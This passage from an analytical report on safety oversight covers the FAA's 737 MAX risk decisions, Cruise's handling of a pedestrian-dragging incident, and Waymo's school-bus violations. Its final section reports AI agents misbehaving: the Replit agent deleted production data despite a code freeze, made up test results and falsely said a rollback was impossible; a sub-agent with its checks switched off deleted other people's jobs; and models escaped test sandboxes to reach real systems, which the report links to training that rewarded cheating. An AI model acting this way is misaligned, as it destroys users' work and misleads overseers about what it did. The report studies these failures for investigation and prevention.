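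However, the average is for a fleet of 4,800, and only 387 MAX aircraft were in service by March 2019. If all 4,800 flew for 30 years, they would fly for 144,000 aircraft-years, with one crash about every 9,400. In seven months, 387 aircraft fly for about 226 aircraft-years, so the expected number of crashes before the repair was about 0.024, or one chance in 40. Assuming 45 years of flying instead of 30 makes it about one in 60. This partly explains why the FAA recorded the risk on its form as "sufficiently low" for flights to continue until Boeing changed the software.

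The calculation depends heavily on how often crews fail. If one crew in 100 fails, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,540 sensor failures. The table shows how the number of crashes changes if the number of sensor failures stays the same and more crews fail.

| Crews that fail to respond correctly | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes in the seven months before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15.4 | about 0.02 |
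| 1 in 10 | 154 | about 0.2 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | about 1 |

By December, two crews had encountered the fault and one had failed. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts would be only 2%. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, made this point at a U.S. House hearing a year later, by which time two of three crews had failed.

Two flights are a small and biased sample, since the FAA would not have been making this calculation if the second crew had landed safely. The directive should also have helped later crews respond faster. A failure rate of 1 in 2 was therefore probably too pessimistic, but 1 in 10 was entirely possible on this evidence, and it implied a 15–20% chance of another crash before July.

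Boeing had useful evidence from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA. The FAA's guidance assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. KNKT later concluded that such assumptions were wrong, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

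### Why the aircraft kept flying

The FAA gave several reasons for letting the aircraft keep flying. An FAA representative told the Washington Examiner that the agency had known from the beginning that the aircraft was unsafe without some action, and that analyses like this one often overstate the danger. The agency believed its warning to pilots was enough for the time being, and Boeing was already changing the software. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that "pilots are part of the system". Stephen Dickson, who became the agency's administrator in August 2019, testified that the FAA had not known the root cause, and that the recorder data had also pointed to problems with the crew's performance and the airline's maintenance.

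The House report called the decision a gamble. Its staff considered the 99% assumption a gross overestimate and noted that Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes, each adding to the risk. They also contrasted Dickson's testimony with his later written answer that, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down.

The last criticism seems right. KNKT took a year to complete a full root-cause analysis, but the FAA needed to know only the mechanism to judge whether flying was safe, and it had described that mechanism in its own directive. The forecast of 15 crashes is weaker evidence against the agency, because it assumed the fleet would go unrepaired, which nobody planned. The agency's worst mistake was basing a decision about the next seven months on a guess about how pilots would respond, when the only two relevant flights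 had already given reason to doubt it.

Boeing's estimate of the repair time was also optimistic. At a meeting in November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". The FAA did not clear the MAX to fly again until November 2020, partly because the second crash led to a much broader redesign. The new software compares readings from both sensors and automatically switches MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The old design at most displayed a message when the sensors disagreed.

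The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, as the directive required. But the aircraft was going so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Regulators in China, Britain, Germany and several other countries grounded the aircraft within two days. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA still found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning Boeing showed Bahrami the two flights' paths overlaid, along with a part from the wreckage showing that the flaps had been up, as they must be for MCAS to activate. Bahrami went to the acting administrator's office and said they needed to ground the fleet. The order came at three that afternoon.

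The FAA was waiting for proof that the crashes were related, whereas the other regulators stopped flights until someone could show that they were not. Stopping flights unnecessarily would have lost the airlines a few days' business, but a third crash would have killed another planeload of people.

### What finding should stop a system, and who may order it?

Grounding a fleet whenever an analysis shows some risk would be unworkable because, as the National Academies observe, the only absolutely safe aircraft is one that is out of service. A strict numerical limit would also give analysts a reason to choose optimistic assumptions, and in this case a single assumption could change the result fiftyfold.

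A better rule would ground an aircraft when the regulator knows how a fault works, the last safeguard has already failed once in service, and the case for flying on depends on an assumption about that safeguard that nobody has properly tested. The FAA had all three facts by early December. The grounding should last until someone tests the assumption, which need not take long. The FAA could have put 20 ordinary airline crews through the failure in a simulator, with MCAS behaving as it had on flight 610. If only one crew in 100 fails, the chance of two or more failures among 20 is under 2%, so two failures would have been strong evidence against the estimate. Twenty successes would have been weaker evidence for it, because they would happen about 12% of the time even with a failure rate of 1 in 10, and because crews in a simulator expect trouble.

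The FAA's administrator had the legal authority to ground the MAX, but the estimate went to a review board in the agency's Seattle office. The board discussed it on 28 November, 12 December and 6 February, with a Boeing representative observing. On 13 February the office's manager and Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX signed a schedule for the repair. The next day Bahrami briefed DeFazio and a colleague, and the FAA described the Lion Air crash to them as a "one-off". Bahrami later said he had not been familiar with the details of the estimate. The FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had seen it.

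In Beer's model, System 3 must act on what the System 3* inspectors find, which fails if the findings never reach anyone with the power to act. One remedy is to apply Beer's escalation clock to audit findings as well as alarms. The Seattle board's estimate would then have gone to the administrator automatically, and the fleet would have been grounded after, say, seven days unless the administrator signed a statement explaining why it was safe to keep flying. The administrator could still have made the wrong choice, but would have known about the problem.

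A stronger version would let the board itself order a short grounding, which only the administrator could lift early or extend. This would be quicker and would protect specialists whose managers tend to side with the manufacturer. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified about a dispute over the MAX's rudder cable in which 13 engineers, a pilot and four managers recorded their disagreement with a decision that one manager signed. Dickson answered that such managers are experts too and may have a broader view. His point is reasonable, and a board that grounded aircraft too readily would soon lose its power to do so. Limiting the grounding to the time needed for a test would reduce the disruption if the board was wrong.

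Giving several independent bodies the power to stop a system also helps, as foreign regulators showed when they grounded the MAX in March 2019. But none of them had grounded it after the Lion Air crash, and they had no published risk estimate to act on. The House committee released the FAA's estimate on 11 December 2019, a year after the FAA produced it. When the National Academies later reviewed the method and made 13 recommendations, the FAA declined to discuss the 2018 estimate with the experts, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

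## Driverless cars: the Cruise collision of 2023 and crash reporting since

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet because its software had misjudged where it had hit her. Unlike the 737 MAX crashes, which began with a faulty sensor, the collision involved no faulty hardware. The car belonged to Cruise, a taxi company in which General Motors (GM) held about 79%. More than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging by the next morning, but the company did not point it out to its main regulators that day. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permit.

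A filing by Cruise (2024) to the California Public Utilities Commission contains the two main investigations, both of which the company paid for. The engineering firm Exponent examined what the car did, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators.

### The collision

At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light at Market Street. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The table gives times relative to the moment the Cruise car hit her.

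| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph without braking. The Cruise car is doing nearly 18 mph in the next lane. |
| 0.8 seconds before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
| 0.25 seconds before | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer to the right. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.8 seconds after | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph. |
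| 5.8 seconds after | The software detects that the left rear wheel has not turned as far as the others, and orders an immediate stop. |
| 8.8 seconds after | The car comes to rest. |

The car had correctly classified the pedestrian and had been tracking her for more than half a minute. Its software predicted where she and the Nissan would go and checked whether either would cross the car's path, but it did not allow for the Nissan hitting her and throwing her sideways. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently, and the car finally braked for an unidentified object in its lane.

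Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane. It braked about half a second and 15 feet later. An attentive human driver needs 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, so a human would probably have hit her too, though earlier braking might have made the impact less severe. But Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have known they had hit something and, unlike the car, would not have driven on without checking.

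### How the fallback action caused harm

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a fallback action based partly on which side of the car had made contact. The car would make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but after a side collision it would make an "outermost lane stop", pulling over to get out of the way of traffic.

The software worked out the point of impact from the object's last recorded position. Just before the collision, the car's lidar, which measures distances with lasers, detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side collision, and the car began to pull over.

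The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have had nowhere else to go. But Cruise's map had the edge of that lane wrong, and the software rejected the car's position. A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software detected her legs briefly but did not track them. The car stopped only because of a mismatch between its wheels, a crude signal that could not identify a person. Quinn Emanuel wrote that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, since it could have kept looking for a place to stop for up to 100 feet or a full block.

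A boiler that shuts off its gas is safe whatever the fault was. A car in traffic has no equivalent safe state, because it can cause another crash if it stays still and drag someone if it moves. Choosing between stopping and moving requires correct information, but a collision may have just made that information unreliable.

Suppose that staying put in a city lane leads to a second injury one time in 1,000, and that dragging someone is ten times as bad as that injury. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that someone is under the car is less than one in 10,000. On a motorway, where staying put might cause an injury one time in 20, the limit would be one in 200. The software had just lost track of a pedestrian, so there was no basis for putting the chance that low.

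Cruise's software had to assign each collision to the front, the rear or one of the sides. If it could also have returned "unknown" and made an emergency stop in response, the map error would not have mattered. A pause would also have helped, because remote staff received a recording within seconds of a collision and could have looked at it before the car moved. Blocking a city lane for half a minute does little harm by comparison.

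### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

Evidence of the dragging reached Cruise quickly. Its contractors began arriving within 15 minutes, and one of them photographed a trail of blood along the car's path. Cruise told him to bring his phone in instead of uploading the pictures to the usual channel. He thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures were in the incident database by 2:23 a.m. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14, but the system didn't notify staff until 6:28, after it had processed all the car's other data.

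Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, used the remote-assistance data to work out what had happened. At 3:45 a.m. he posted his findings in a chat channel with 77 colleagues. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 meeting where the findings were discussed, and senior leadership discussed them at 6:45.

By then Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with press coverage. Early news stories had blamed the Cruise car alone, and executives wanted to show that the Nissan had hit the woman first, which was true. They decided not to amend their original statement, and staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact.

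At 10:30 that morning, Cruise met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, a Cruise lawyer considered the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly". The team planned to play the full video and wait for questions, but Wood's home internet connection kept failing and the regulators never saw it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, even when the two sides agreed that a car should not move while someone is trapped under it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 that afternoon.

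Less than an hour later, Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although NHTSA required "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who drafted it told Quinn Emanuel he had not known about the dragging. A lawyer who did know asked for changes to the wording but did not ask for the dragging to be added. For the ten-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident or the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", referring to the pedestrian's medical condition, and the update stated that there was nothing new. Cruise reported the dragging in its 30-day report, after GM had pressed the matter.

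Engineers had asked at lunchtime on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the collision an "edge case". By Cruise's count, it was the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. But one such injury in five million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 0.9 million miles to one in 200 million, so the record could not show that the risk was small. The engineers knew that the car had driven on with someone underneath it. As with the MAX, such a finding has to reach someone who will stop the system.

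### The suspension, the penalties and the findings

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October. The DMV accused Cruise of showing it only part of the video, and said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise employees maintained that they had played the whole video, and a forensic review could not determine which version they had played. In November Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision.

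Vogt resigned, Cruise dismissed nine executives, and in December 2023 it laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In 2024 Cruise paid penalties of $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA, plus a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Losing the permit evidently cost Cruise far more than the $2.1 million in penalties.

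Exponent completed its analysis on 12 December 2023, ten weeks after the collision. It identified the car's misclassification of the impact as a side collision as the root cause of the dragging and the map error as a contributing factor, and found no hardware failure. Engineers needed those findings to repair the software, but regulators could have acted on the chart of the car's second movement that Cruise had by noon on the first day.

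Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead them. The criminal case makes that conclusion look generous. Smith (2024), a law professor, pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included GM and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The firm also did not interview any regulators. These gaps weaken the report's judgments about motive more than its timeline, which rests largely on timestamped messages and files.

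### The crash-reporting order

Cruise's written reports had to satisfy NHTSA's Standing General Order, which the agency first served on 108 companies in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers makers and operators of automated driving systems, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and makers of "Level 2" assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human remains responsible.

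A crash counts for reporting if the system was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. Without that window, a company could leave a crash unreported because its system had handed control back to the driver a second earlier. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed several other requirements.

| Type of crash | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
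| Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag inflates | Report within one day of learning of it, and an update after ten days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | The same | Report within five days, for automated systems only |
| Other damage, automated systems | Monthly report, however small the damage | Monthly report, except for damage of $1,000 or less when another vehicle ran into the automated one |
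| Other damage, Level 2 | No report | No report |

If a company learns something materially new after filing a five-day report, it must file an update by the middle of the next month. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring fines of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) quoted NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, as saying the changes would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process while still advancing safety". Dropping the requirement to report small bumps caused by other drivers seems sensible. Extending the deadline from one day to five does little direct harm, because both are too slow for an alarm, but it gives a company more time before it has to commit to an account. A five-day deadline would have given Cruise until 7 October to report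 the San Francisco collision, the day after *Forbes* reported the dragging. However, a short deadline does not guarantee a full account, since Cruise met the one-day deadline with a report that was wrong.

Companies can still report sooner. On 23 January 2026 a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, as NHTSA (2026) recorded when it opened an investigation.

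The order is useful for finding crashes that deserve investigation, but much less useful for comparing companies, because it does not require them to report how many miles their fleets drove. Suppose one company reports 100 crashes and another reports 20. If the first fleet drove 50 million miles and the second drove 4 million, the first had two crashes per million miles and the second had five. Even those rates would need adjusting, since driving in central San Francisco is harder than driving on an empty suburban road. NHTSA also cautions that several companies may report the same crash, with different details.

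Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, which allows comparisons with human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers did, in a statement in Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. The crash reports alone are not enough to check such a claim. They also omit dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, so no crash report was due when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses.

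### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025 the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV showed video of a Waymo car driving around such a bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists "Media Reports" as the prompt.

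Waymo gave its own explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long included a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the release, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

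No onboard alarm responded because nothing had gone wrong by the software's criteria. The sensors and collision-avoidance system were working, and driving on was the planned action. The fault became visible only when someone compared the car's actions with the legal requirements.

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring staff picked up an event that the company later identified as the first of its kind. In October its engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent, and found the cause. On 30 October Waymo decided to make an urgent software update, which it installed between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

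Schools found more cases, with 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car drove on while a student was crossing in front of it. The Austin district said five of its violations happened in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the cars may not have had the update yet in November, but all of them had it by December.

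A case from 12 January 2026 was caused instead by a remote assistant's mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, reports that a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a question to an assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Stopping to ask was a good fallback action, but it failed, as Cruise's had, because the car lacked correct information. Updating the car's software would not have corrected the assistant's mistake.

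Five human drivers passed the same bus, so the human standard here is low, and Waymo's safety board had looked at human violation rates before deciding on the recall. But unlike one driver's mistake, a bad software release can spread the same behavior to thousands of cars within weeks. A good release can spread just as quickly, so it matters a great deal whether this one worked.

NHTSA reopened that question on 6 November 2026 with a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 cars, nearly three-quarters of Waymo's own fleet, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) pointed out that the agency gave no total.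 Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March.

Neither statement shows whether the update worked. Suppose there were 25 incidents in the two months before the update and 30 in the nine school months after it. Most incidents would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 12.5 to 3.3, and the rate per vehicle would have fallen further if the fleet was growing. Citations are also a poor measure, because police must learn of a violation and decide to issue one. The evidence does show that the update did not end the behaviour, and a recall for driving past children getting on a bus ought to come close to ending it.

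Waymo could have reduced the risk while it looked for the causes. The Austin district had asked it to keep its cars off the road when students were travelling to and from school. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so and whether it had a fix. The January car passed its bus at 7:55 on a school morning, so Waymo was still operating at those hours. In a separate 2026 recall, Waymo limited where and when its cars could drive in bad weather before it had a permanent remedy (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo would have lost some rides at busy times if it had set a similar limit around school buses.

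### Who should see the data

Companies have several reasons for wanting to disclose less. Cruise's communications chief said the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Its staff saw the crash report as a notice that a crash had occurred, and argued that NHTSA could have asked more questions. They also complained that a formal investigation was "reputationally harmful, particularly in a nascent industry". Waymo has worried about competition. In 2022 it went to court to stop the California DMV from releasing parts of its permit application, arguing that rivals could learn from how its cars handle difficult situations, and the court ruled in its favor.

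These concerns are partly legitimate. Early stories about the San Francisco collision did blame the wrong car, and a company that publishes more can look worse than one that publishes nothing. But Cruise's critics were asking for narrower disclosure. The DMV wanted to know that the car had moved a second time, and even Quinn Emanuel called it "fundamentally flawed" to expect a video to explain that.

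The reporting order lets companies ask NHTSA to keep three items from the public: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA still sees all three, so this confidentiality need not hinder its own investigations. But outsiders who want to know whether two companies' cars are making the same mistake need the written account most. A statement such as "The car stopped and then moved 20 feet" does not reveal how the software works, and NHTSA could insist on publishing what a car did while keeping the design secret.

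For school buses, the most useful addition would be a count of how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped bus and how often they pass it. Waymo could produce both figures by searching its driving logs for cars that moved before a stop arm went back in. NHTSA, which formally asked the company for information on 3 December 2025 (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025), could use both figures to test the update directly. The district could check Waymo's figures against its own, because its buses carry cameras that record the vehicles passing them.

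## AI agents at work on live computer systems, 2025–26

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines an agent as a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, makes a series of decisions in a loop, and determines for itself how to carry out a task. An AI agent working on a company's computers acts by running commands, and it can change anything its permissions allow.

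An AI agent works in a loop. On each turn, a language model receives the task and writes a next step, such as a command to list the tables in a database. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, runs the command and adds the result to the text the model receives on the next turn. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished. An agent can also start sub-agents, which run their own loops, to do parts of the work.

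A chatbot's bad advice does no harm until someone follows it, but an agent's scaffold runs each command immediately, so the output is what *The Agentic Governance Gap* (Chatterjee, 2026) calls "an action already taken". Deleting a database table can take less than a second, and the agent may have run several more commands before anyone reads the first. A company could require a person to approve every command, but Chatterjee points out that companies adopt agents to remove that bottleneck.

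### The Replit deletion

Replit's online service has an agent that builds software from instructions in ordinary English. Jason Lemkin was trying it out in July 2025. He had founded SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs, according to the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578*, a copy of a story in The Register. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. On 18 July he posted that it had deleted his entire database.

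Software teams usually keep the development database, where they can experiment, separate from the production database that real users depend on. Replit's agent was doing development work, but its permissions also covered the production data. The code freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and evidently nothing in the software enforced it.

Lemkin questioned the agent afterwards and published screenshots of its replies. SFist (2025) reported that the agent described a "catastrophic failure of judgment" in these replies and said it had "panicked". The table compares the agent's account with other evidence.

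| The agent's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the production data. | Correct. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it. |
| It had disregarded an instruction to show all proposed changes first. | This fits Lemkin's own account of his instructions. |
| It had panicked. | No record could confirm or refute this. |
| A rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because every version of the database was gone. | False. The rollback worked. |
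| It had tested the software and got certain results. | The agent had reportedly made up test results. |

The false claim about the rollback also delayed the recovery, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events. The same entry lists "significant data loss", which is hard to reconcile with Lemkin's post, reproduced in LatestLY, that the rollback had worked after all. Fortune (2025) also reported that he got the data back.

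As The Stack pointed out, Replit's guide for new users had stated all along that a rollback reverses database changes. The guide described this as a feature of the development environment, so Lemkin could not be certain that a rollback would restore live data. He could have found out by trying one, but he asked the agent and got a wrong answer.

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollbacks and add a planning-only mode, where customers can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Separating the databases would have prevented this deletion regardless of what the model wrote, because its commands could not have reached the production database.

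### Why the agent's explanation cannot serve as the audit

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the language model answered the same way it had produced the command, by continuing the text it had received. That text included the conversation and the results of earlier commands, but no reliable record of the calculations that had produced those commands. A person who had just deleted a database might well write "I panicked", so the model was likely to write it whether or not anything like panic had occurred. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, caution that even the reasoning a model writes before acting does not always match the process behind the action.

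The agent's explanation that it panicked would have been of little use even if true, because engineers cannot fix panic. Asking "why" a few more times gives a more useful answer. The data disappeared because the agent ran a destructive command, which worked because the agent's permissions covered the production database. They covered it because Replit had not separated the two databases. Replit could separate them, and its engineers could confirm the problem from the permission settings without asking the agent.

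Lemkin at least had a conversation to compare with the database. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had no record at all of a deletion that it disclosed in August 2026. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from a cybersecurity blog, summarises the company's account:

1. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI, and its automated monitoring did not cover it.
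2. Old instructions that nobody had revisited made the agent start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off.
3. One sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs, the programs that people had set to run on the cluster.
4. Staff found out because the jobs were gone.

Anthropic believes that the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but acknowledges that it cannot confirm this. A badly written command could have matched more jobs than the agent intended, which would be an ordinary programming error. The agent could also have deleted other people's jobs to free up computing power for its own, which would be evidence that the model does harm to get a task done.

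If the cluster had let each agent delete only the jobs it had started, it would have blocked the other deletions in either case, without anyone needing to know why this agent went further. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping their permission checks. Without a log, however, the company cannot tell whether the event should change its view of the model, which it also uses elsewhere.

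### What investigators need

Ezell and colleagues adapt methods that aviation investigators use to study human error. They look for three kinds of cause. System factors are choices in training and design, such as a scaffold that fails to filter malicious text. Contextual factors are specific to the job, such as unclear instructions or more access than the task requires. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out a step, though they use the term without assuming that a model thinks like a person. One event can involve all three, and each may suggest a different fix.

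Investigators then need records that can test these possibilities. The table applies the list in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* to the two deletions.

| Record | A question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Activity log, with every input, output and time | Which command deleted the jobs, and what had the sub-agent read just before? |
| Prompts and other context | Was the code freeze still in the text that the model received when it wrote the command? |
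| Versions and change logs for the model and scaffold | Did the trouble start with a recent update? |
| Tool records, including permissions, errors and the state before and after | Why could a development agent reach production data? |

A long conversation may exceed the amount of text a model can receive at once, so a scaffold may shorten it. If the scaffold had dropped Lemkin's instruction, repeating it in stronger words would not have been a lasting fix. If the model received the instruction and still wrote the command, the cause was something other than the shortening. A log of the model's exact input would show whether the instruction was there, which the conversation on Lemkin's screen could not.

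Outsiders rarely get the records needed to explain an AI system's failure. In 2025 security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. They reported the flaw, known as EchoLeak, and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues note that the public notices did not show whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for the user's request or had identified it as foreign and complied anyway. Without the prompts, the model's reasoning and the details of the repair, nobody outside Microsoft could judge how much risk remained.

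Investigators can rerun an agent without its remembering the incident, an advantage they don't have with a human operator. The Three Mile Island crew would have remembered the accident in any re-enactment. An investigator with the same model, scaffold and inputs can run an agent a hundred times, then remove one instruction or permission and see how often the result changes. Because a model can respond differently to the same text, repeated runs also show how often each result occurs. The reruns require the exact version of every component, so the version numbers belong in the incident report.

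Logs contain personal and commercial secrets and cost money to store, so it is hard to decide how long to keep them. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep logs for a default period, extend it when an investigation requires, and store logs for longer where agents do risky work such as handling money. An extension helps only if someone notices the problem before the default period ends.

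### Finding the faulty step automatically

Reading logs by hand is slow, especially when several agents work together and one agent's mistake shows up only in another's work. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could read them instead. Their dataset, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, labeled with the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error.

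In a test of three automated methods, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for naming the exact step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Even OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, among the strongest reasoning models at the time, were not accurate enough for practical use.

At 14.2% accuracy, about six in seven of the steps named were wrong. A random guess in a 50-step log would be right 2% of the time, so the methods may have picked up something useful, but an engineer who trusted the answer would usually try to fix the wrong step. Finding the agent responsible is easier partly because there are fewer agents than steps.

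The test also assumes that each failure has one responsible agent and one decisive step. In the cluster deletion, an investigator could reasonably choose the old instructions, the launch of sub-agents without checks, or the delete command as the decisive step. As with Three Mile Island, the choice depends on what the investigator can change. A method that listed all three would be more useful than one that picked only the step the test counts as correct, although it would score worse.

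Models have improved greatly since early 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to what automatic analysis can do at the end of 2026. Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts this summer give some newer evidence, though on the easier task of finding which runs went wrong.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from a sealed test environment. The news prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, as the owners of other reactors should have checked their plants after Davis-Besse. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

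Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff had used an agent to find the relevant transcripts, but it missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the set in August while gathering files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

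This search was far more thorough than the first, but rediscovering four known incidents is a weak check on it. A search that caught only half of all incidents would still catch all four about one time in 16. The four were also alike, because the same outside partner built all the tests and each incident involved a misconfiguration that left the internet connection open. A better check would be to plant a few dozen varied examples among the transcripts and count how many the search found.

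The January incident also shows the risk of deleting logs early. Anthropic found it about seven months later, by which time a 30-day retention limit would have erased the transcripts needed to find it.

The tests' instructions had stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, and in one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly blames this set-up for the behaviour but also identifies two faults in the models. One is what the company calls motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that the systems it is acting on are real. The other is recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal.

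Anthropic suspected that these faults came partly from training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, more so than the same model before that training or several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment is good evidence that such training can cause this kind of behaviour, but weaker evidence about the models in the four incidents, which had a different training history. Anthropic presents the link as a hypothesis.

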